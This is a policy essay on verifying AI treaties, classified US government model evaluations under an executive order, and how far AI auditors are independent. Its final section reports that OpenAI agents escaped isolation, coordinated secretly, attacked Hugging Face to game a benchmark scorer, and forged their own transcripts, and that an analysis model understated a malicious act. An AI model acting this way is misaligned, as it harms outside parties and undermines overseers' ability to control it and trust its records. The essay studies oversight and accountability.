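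Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty but expect it to have trouble hiring. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that cannot match industry salaries might borrow staff from governments or developers, and would then have the same problem UNSCOM had with loaned experts.

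### Inspections that need no accuser

Tips also fail when no state wants to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not invoked challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They propose automatic triggers instead. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any records companies volunteered. An anomaly in the data would give inspectors the right to visit without a request from any state.

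An automatic trigger might require inspectors to visit any site that used 20% more electricity for two weeks than its declared chips could explain. No state would have to name a rival or expose a source to prompt such a visit. Frequent automatic visits would also disguise those that followed a tip. If inspectors arrived at a building that an intelligence agency had reported, neither the agency nor the accused state could be sure that the tip had prompted the visit.

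Negotiators would have to choose the thresholds carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres hide a violation, and a trigger flags 80% of violators and 2% of honest sites each year. Inspectors would make about 28 visits and find 8 violations. The 20 wasted visits seem tolerable, especially if everyone knows that an automatic visit is not an accusation. But if the trigger flagged 10% of honest sites, inspectors would make 99 wasted visits.

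Automatic triggers also depend on whoever supplies the data. A government that controls its power grid could falsify the readings, and a hidden site with its own generator might not appear in them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that even accurate readings cannot show what a computation is for, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Automatic triggers could replace some tips, but inspectors would still need tips to find sites that leave no trace in the data.

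### Limiting what the verifier receives

Rules about sharing information work only if people follow them, while technical barriers can keep the information from reaching those people at all. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the term *filterability* for the aim that monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

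Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, describes how two rival states might do this. The system relies on *hashes*, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate the code, but nobody can practically work back from the code to the data, or alter the data without changing the code. It would work roughly like this:

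1. Devices on the data centre's network cables calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, the state that is checking. The operator sees the same output and confirms that it contains nothing else.
2. The operator keeps the original traffic or a way to reproduce it.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks for a check of the data behind them.
4. The operator loads that data into an isolated set of computers on its own premises. Each side has a computer there that it trusts. Both confirm that the data match the hashes, rerun the computation and look for violations.
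5. If the two computers agree, they release a result in a format that both sides settled beforehand. When nothing is wrong, this might be only a list of the hashes they checked.

Random checks can catch rare violations without exposing the records that aren't checked. If a fraction *f* of the records break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one record in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance.

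Both sides must trust the parts that direct the data, but neither has to trust the other's chips. These parts include optical splitters made of fused glass, which are simple enough to inspect with a microscope. Both sides also depend on guards and sensors to prevent anyone from rewiring the system. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

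The system is still only a design, which Cankaya published to attract criticism. One unsolved problem is how to tell cheating from a technical fault when a check fails. A verifier could also rig its device to produce a fault, because the failure itself would send out one bit of information. Cankaya therefore suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

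### Testing a model remotely

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider a different task, in which an outside evaluator tests a developer's model over a network. They would prefer evaluators to work on site, but expect states to resist foreign evaluators over concerns about sovereignty and espionage. The embedded teams of 2026 gained access at the developers' invitation, which avoids the diplomatic problem without solving it.

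For remote tests, Tlaie and Farrell combine controls on information at every stage. The developer limits which requests an evaluator can make, and a digital signature confirms that the evaluator is testing the right model. Before results leave the system, software adds statistical noise so that readers can't reconstruct individual pieces of training data. Only authorised people can release a report, and permanent logs record who had access to what. The same permissions could enforce a one-way rule, for instance by letting an agency submit test questions but not read the answers.

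Some of the tools are much closer to use than others:

| Tool | What it hides | What people must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's hashes and isolated computers | Everything except the agreed result | Their own computers, the optical parts and physical security | Working draft |
| Trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor | The model and test data, from whoever runs the machine | The chip's maker and supply chain | Promising, but Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters |
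| Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it | The model and data, even from the evaluator | The encryption and the software that applies it | Far from ready for modern language models, according to Tlaie and Farrell |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why | Everything except the truth of the claim | The proof's assumptions, and that it covers the right data | Unproven on the largest models |

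Tlaie and Farrell consider trusted execution environments the most promising way to protect a model during a test, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Both views are reasonable for the cases they address. A developer and a non-profit evaluator may both be willing to rely on a chipmaker, but China would have little reason to rely on an American one.

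Zero-knowledge proofs may also face theoretical limits. Ideally, a check would reveal only the answer and take much less time than the original computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier work that found limits on fast checking for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy isn't required.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the next few years. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a *mutually verified data centre*, which both sides have examined and can use to run confidential checks.

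Daley still considers it conjecture that any such system could keep secrets from a hostile state. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but this is far from a test against a national intelligence service. A long series of even narrow reports may reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially to an agency that combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and chip shipments. States have accepted some exposure before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

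These systems would be most useful for checking tips about declared data centres. If an agency suspected the activity in a particular week, the verifier could request checks on that week's hashes, mixed with random ones so that the operator could not tell which week was under suspicion. Even if the agency was the verifier, it would receive only the agreed result. But the undeclared building in the satellite image would have no devices on its cables and no stored hashes, so inspectors would have to go there in person.

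## Government evaluators that work under security agencies

International inspectorates for AI have only been proposed, but governments already test frontier models themselves. In the United States, security agencies have done a growing share of this testing since June 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, helps write one of the tests, and its director decides which models count as dangerous. A one-way rule cannot apply here because the agency that supplies the secret information also makes the finding.

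### What secret knowledge adds to a test

When a model tells an evaluator how to make a nerve agent, the danger depends on whether the steps would work. A chemist who knows only the published literature may be unable to tell, but someone with access to classified weapons data can. That person may also notice that a vague-looking answer contains a detail governments have tried hard to keep secret.

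CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two American arrangements of this kind. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has worked with the national laboratories on evaluations that use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

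Secret knowledge also helps with hacking tests. An intelligence agency may know of unpublished flaws in common software. If a model finds one, that is good evidence of skill, because it cannot have memorised the answer from its training data. The test works only while the flaw stays secret, since later models could learn about it once it is published. Publication could also let attackers exploit the flaw.

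Evaluators can learn from threat reports what criminals and foreign governments are attempting, and test for those attacks. CSET points out that agencies cannot share everything, since a report may expose its source. AI companies also have useful information because they can see how attackers try to misuse their products.

### What secrecy takes away

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Suppose the NSA has a secret benchmark of 100 hacking problems and calls a model dangerous if it solves at least 60. A model that can solve 58% of such problems would still have about a 38% chance of reaching 60, because the agency might pick more of the problems it can solve. Readers could see that the decision was close if the NSA published the score and the number of problems, but not if it published only the label, which would be the same for a score of 60 as for a score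 of 95.

Outsiders also cannot look for flaws in a test they have never seen. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report of 8 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, said that older methods would check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake it made on the way. Outside researchers can find and correct this kind of weakness if the test is published, but if it is classified, someone with a security clearance has to notice it.

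Outsiders also cannot contest the threshold. Choosing 60 instead of 40 is partly a technical judgement and partly a decision about how much risk the public should accept, and intelligence analysts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. A developer that disagrees with its label is in much the same position as a state accused on the basis of a tip it cannot see.

### Executive Order 14409

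President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of models' hacking abilities:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a civilian body separate from CAISI) develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
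2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

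The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, and his adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let labs comply without delaying releases.

The wording does not define a covered frontier model beyond the secret threshold. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn its own model's score. Section 3(a) also refers to determining the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, this could mean only the threshold, but most commentators assume that the director also rules on each model. Either way, the director has great influence because the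 threshold determines a model's label.

The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consults on the design of the review, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about the determination. The benchmark covers only hacking, so government evaluators would have to use other arrangements for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where classified data may matter even more.

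### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) bars using the order to create a compulsory licence. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that a developer who declines to join the programme still can't refuse the label. He seems right, since the text does not require a developer's consent to the determination. In practice, though, the NSA would need the developer's help to test a model that nobody outside the company can use.

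The label imposes no duty by itself, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the Commerce Department's export-control office sent Anthropic a directive ten days after Trump signed the order. Within ninety minutes, worldwide access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had stopped. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners, and the office lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive rested on export-control law, not on the order, but a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review would probably still keep it in mind.

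The NSA may also want covered models for its own use. A model that finds unknown software flaws can help a spy agency break into foreign computers as well as help defenders repair the flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, that directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order subjects the government's access to requirements on use and nondisclosure. These could bar the NSA from operational use of a model under review, but nobody has published them. UNSCOM's camera relays in Iraq raised a similar problem.

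### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI was never fully open. The Congressional Research Service notes that its earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. But CAISI published some results, including assessments of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give CAISI models before release. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* cited the announcement as saying that CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Reuters checked the site and found that the announcement page was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, and officials did not immediately explain why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

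According to unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in June, White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the executive order. The same people said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had now told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that the whole administration was working closely together.

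Later evidence supports part of this account. In November the Associated Press stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and reported that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. It is therefore well established that the reports stopped, but the claims about who stopped them and why still depend on unnamed sources. The people who spoke to the *Journal* described a struggle over who controls evaluation, in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. They also said that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies, which would mean the change mainly affected who could read the results.

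### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. Even if things are unclassified, the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

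Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act four days later and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the review, and the terms on which companies had joined GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the order also created. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government still refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which draws on the government's letter and index of 30 October, the government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document dated 31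 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The government withheld that document under Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information; Exemption 3, which protects what another law keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which protects privileged and internal discussions. Using Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which suggested that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or the official spoke imprecisely. The judge can settle the matter by reading the pages in private.

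### A new name and an informal line to the White House

By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its new director had lost the job in April within days of starting, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the center as acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If they are right, the arrangement would be harder to scrutinize than a formal transfer, which would produce an order that Congress could question and a court could review. An informal request might leave only emails and phone calls. The staff would formally remain at NIST, but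 they would know that the White House office expected to hear their results first.

Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit politics or the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an office that pays for a test has more influence over it.

Trump has also put intelligence and defence officials in charge of wider AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads his new Super Intelligence Force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is also a member. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the group does not include CISA, and experts told him that it could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure as a result. The order still gives CISA a role in the benchmark,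 but the president's attention is now on the new group.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also works with an intelligence agency, but it is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to emphasise security threats. It has published results on named models, including joint reports with its American counterpart in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, its annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million.

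British evaluators can therefore use an intelligence agency's knowledge without leaving the final judgement to its director. The British public sees more than the American public does, but mainly because ministers have allowed it. The institute is part of a ministry and no statute guarantees its right to publish, so ministers could tell it to stop, much as White House officials reportedly told CAISI. Britain's freedom-of-information law also exempts anything that GCHQ supplied.

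### The case for secrecy

Critics of the order accept some of the reasons for a classified benchmark. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them to avoid the label. Detailed results would show thieves which model was most worth stealing. CSET adds that a government may want to keep a new capability secret for a while to give itself time to respond, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

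Expertise is a stronger argument for putting evaluators under security agencies. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise world-class and critical to dealing with the weaknesses of leading models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI could not easily hire people with that expertise on $10 million a year. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights non-profit, asked what role government testing still has if companies also hire outside evaluators, as six of them pledged to do in a voluntary White House accord. A good answer is that government evaluators can use classified knowledge, which private auditors cannot buy.

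Supporters also value the early warning. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the review as an "early look" at powerful models that will make the government more aware of security risks. Semafor's columnist argues that the government is not concealing a reliable safety test, because nobody has one yet. He sees the review's real use as giving the government a head start on what is coming, including for offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. This candid defence also confirms that the government has reasons to want the models beyond checking their safety.

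These arguments justify hiding test questions, answers and detailed results, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding how long a review may last, what legal authority it has or who counts as a trusted partner. For example, a developer cannot train a model to cheat on the rules for choosing trusted partners.

### What the critics object to

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a policy memo on the order. The memo objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The NSA could wrongly decide that a harmless model meets the standard, which would take up the developer's time without improving security. It could also miss a dangerous model, which would then be released without the safeguards it needed. The memo adds that developers have less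 reason to volunteer for a test if they cannot check whether the government applies it to their rivals in the same way.

Hickok criticizes the order for lacking democratic control. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. By contrast, regulators who assess drugs and cars publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, which seems a reasonable doubt since many of them are targets of NSA surveillance.

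Secrecy about the framework also makes other auditors' work harder. Protect Democracy gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published long accounts of what went wrong. But evaluators who want to prevent a repeat cannot find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. A security agency may also look hardest for the dangers it already worries about. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that outsiders will have trouble telling whether the threshold reflects any other dangers.

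Another objection concerns the government's own motives. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers models that a developer has secretly trained to favour a particular person or group. Executive agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for. Those officials also have power over the labs through government contracts, competition law and export licences for chips, so a lab might try to please them without being asked. The foundation does not claim that this has happened, and the danger applies to any administration.

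### Remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes placing an outside assessor between the developer and the NSA. The assessor would be a federally funded research and development center, a non-profit laboratory that works mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still write the classified benchmark. The Defense Department would assign each model to a center, which would test it on isolated computers and keep the full logs and code. For each standard, the center would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would read the report and decide.

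This would fix some of the technical problems. With full logs, a second centre could repeat the work, and "undetermined" would be an accurate label for the model that scored 60 out of 100. The centres would have no financial tie to developers, but they would be much less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for the work. Their contracts require them to disclose their activities fully to their government sponsors, which the memo treats as a safeguard. The memo suggests a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million, 3 to 7.5 times what CAISSI gets.

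The memo also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. In 2021 CISA set up a partnership with industry without clear rules for joining. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models under unpublished criteria by August 2026. Without published criteria, an organisation such as a small water utility cannot apply because it does not know what would qualify it.

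The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the GAO or as a new body. It would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and publish where possible. It would need extensive access to those models. The foundation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors who found the goal had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only query the model failed. This evaluator would not be neutral either, because Congress has its own political interests, but a president could not quietly tell it to stop publishing. The foundation suggests that non-profits start now by testing the commercial models that congressional offices use.

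De Mooy's proposals would need the least new administrative machinery. She would keep the test methods classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, as export rules for encryption long stated the key length that required a licence. The government would have to finish each review by a fixed date, choose one of a few possible outcomes and give written reasons. The developer could appeal to another authority, and could release the model if the government missed the date. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and Congress would get unclassified summaries. Budd asked the White House only to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

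| Remedy | Who checks the NSA's technical work? | What the public would learn | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded centres and published partner criteria | Cleared scientists whom the Defense Department pays | Who can become a trusted partner | Money and a decision by the administration |
| Evaluator under Congress | Staff outside the executive branch | Whatever the evaluator can safely publish | A new law and deep access to models |
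| Public triggers and unclassified summaries | Nobody new, though developers could appeal | What triggers a review, how long it takes and how it ends | A decision by the administration, or a law |

Unclassified summaries should come first, because they take little effort and expose no test questions. They would not reveal a badly designed benchmark, so they work best alongside an assessor who can see the classified material. The NSA could also publish a hash of the benchmark and threshold before it tests the first model, so a judge or a cleared congressional aide could later confirm the agency had not changed the test to favour one developer.

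The administration could adopt most of these measures without Congress, but so far it has moved in the opposite direction. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration in October to urge federal safety standards and mandatory independent testing. A law would protect the evaluators better than a promise, because later officials could withdraw a promise as easily as someone removed the announcement in May.

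## What auditors learn from the developers they audit

Hans Blix was not inspecting the intelligence agencies that gave him tips, so he could refuse to send findings back to them. AI auditors, however, get most of their evidence from the developer they are auditing. If they told the developer nothing, they could not ask for a missing log, find out whether an odd record had an innocent explanation, or warn engineers about a fault that needed fixing that day. The developer can usually also see which files auditors open when they work on its computers.

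Auditors therefore have to limit the developer's influence in other ways. A developer can steer an audit by shaping its scope, selecting the records, choosing which staff auditors may interview and reviewing the draft. The audit fee and any other business between the two organisations can also give the developer influence. A developer may also offer tips about its rivals. METR's investigation of a hacking incident in July 2026 is unusually useful evidence on most of these points because the investigators described the terms they worked under.

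### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the benchmark's scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

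Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the analysis. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

### Who set the questions

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the bad behaviour.

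The investigators concluded that it had. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs through the intended flaw, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it directs attention to the test. The agreed list had no matching question about how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour or whether its safeguards should have stopped it. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents. The investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

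OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and the investigators had no remit to check this. They had better evidence for the end date, because Hugging Face had published its own account of when it cut the agents off, and the transcripts matched it. A victim's records are valuable to an auditor because the developer does not control them.

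OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation's dates still excluded much of this activity. The date limit also weakened one of the investigators' findings. Agents had tried hard to rewrite their own transcripts, and the investigators found no case in which they had succeeded by 13 July. But the investigators could not rule out success over the next few days, when the agents had gained more access. The report is therefore good evidence about one week in July, but little evidence about whether similar attacks happened at other times.

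### How complete the records were

OpenAI selected the first transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and reasoning. It supplied more as the work went on:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Nobody had measured it |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
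| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including nearly 1,200 from a new search | A little over 90% |

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from their copy of the main message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages to reach its estimate of 30%.

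For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the main week that mentioned the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. If the new transcripts had covered the agents behind only 95% of messages, the chance of a result at least that good would have been about 4%.

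The larger set changed the findings. At least 96 transcripts contained forged entries, in which an agent had faked a command's output. The investigators had not known about this technique when they wrote their earlier drafts. They had also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a group project, but now learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others.

The first set could mislead even if OpenAI had hidden nothing. OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion, a sensible way to investigate a break-in. But an agent that mainly handed out assignments or worked on forging transcripts might leave few such signs, so the search was likely to miss part of the collaboration the investigators had come to study.

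On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They were willing to continue without it as long as they could state clearly what was missing, and OpenAI chose that option, saying that reconstructing the full records would take much longer. It assembled the larger set after the investigators pointed out the gap in their next draft. Their right to describe gaps in public probably helped, because it gave OpenAI a reason to fill them. The exchange also depended on the investigators being able to share information with OpenAI, since a strict one-way rule would have prevented them from showing it what was missing.

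This check can detect a careless selection, but OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board, and a company that wanted to deceive auditors could remove the same agents from both. The investigators also had to take OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts and that they included every critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

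The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved under slightly different conditions.

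They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but were not confident that they would have detected them.

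More copies of Sol would not have solved this. Ghanem and Al-Bander model the problem by supposing that reviewers who share technical components all miss a fault for the same reason with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* reviewers miss it is then:

γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*

If γ is 20% and *q* is 30%, one reviewer misses 44% of faults and two miss about 27%. More reviewers bring the figure closer to 20% but never below it. A reviewer built on a different model could catch some of the remaining faults. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI would have let METR use one. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send confidential transcripts to a rival's servers, but the investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's machines.

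### Who edited the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not public. The two sides tried to agree on wording for each redaction. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. This arrangement is clever because they could have changed that statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it.

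The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the parts they were unsure how to interpret. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

The investigators submitted at least six versions between 1 and 21 August. In response to OpenAI's feedback, they corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A footnote provides the best evidence in the case that a developer can influence an auditor it does not pay. In it, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations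 affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

OpenAI learned more from the process than the investigators learned about OpenAI's plans. It used their assessment in its technical report, which came out on the same day as the assessment. The investigators did not see the technical report beforehand, so they could not check its claims before publication.

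A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the report, argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The criticism of the terms is fair, and OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. But OpenAI's control over the text did not keep out the findings that hundreds of its agents cooperated in an attack on another company and forged records of their actions.

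### Employees who talk to auditors

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Tomek Korbak has described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post of 8 October on X. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", but had given him no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes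 Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company had never fired anyone for that.

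The two sides' accounts overlap more than they seem to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, which suggests that contact with outsiders was part of its case, as Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether that was the true reason for the firings. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policy, the messages and the results of OpenAI's investigation.

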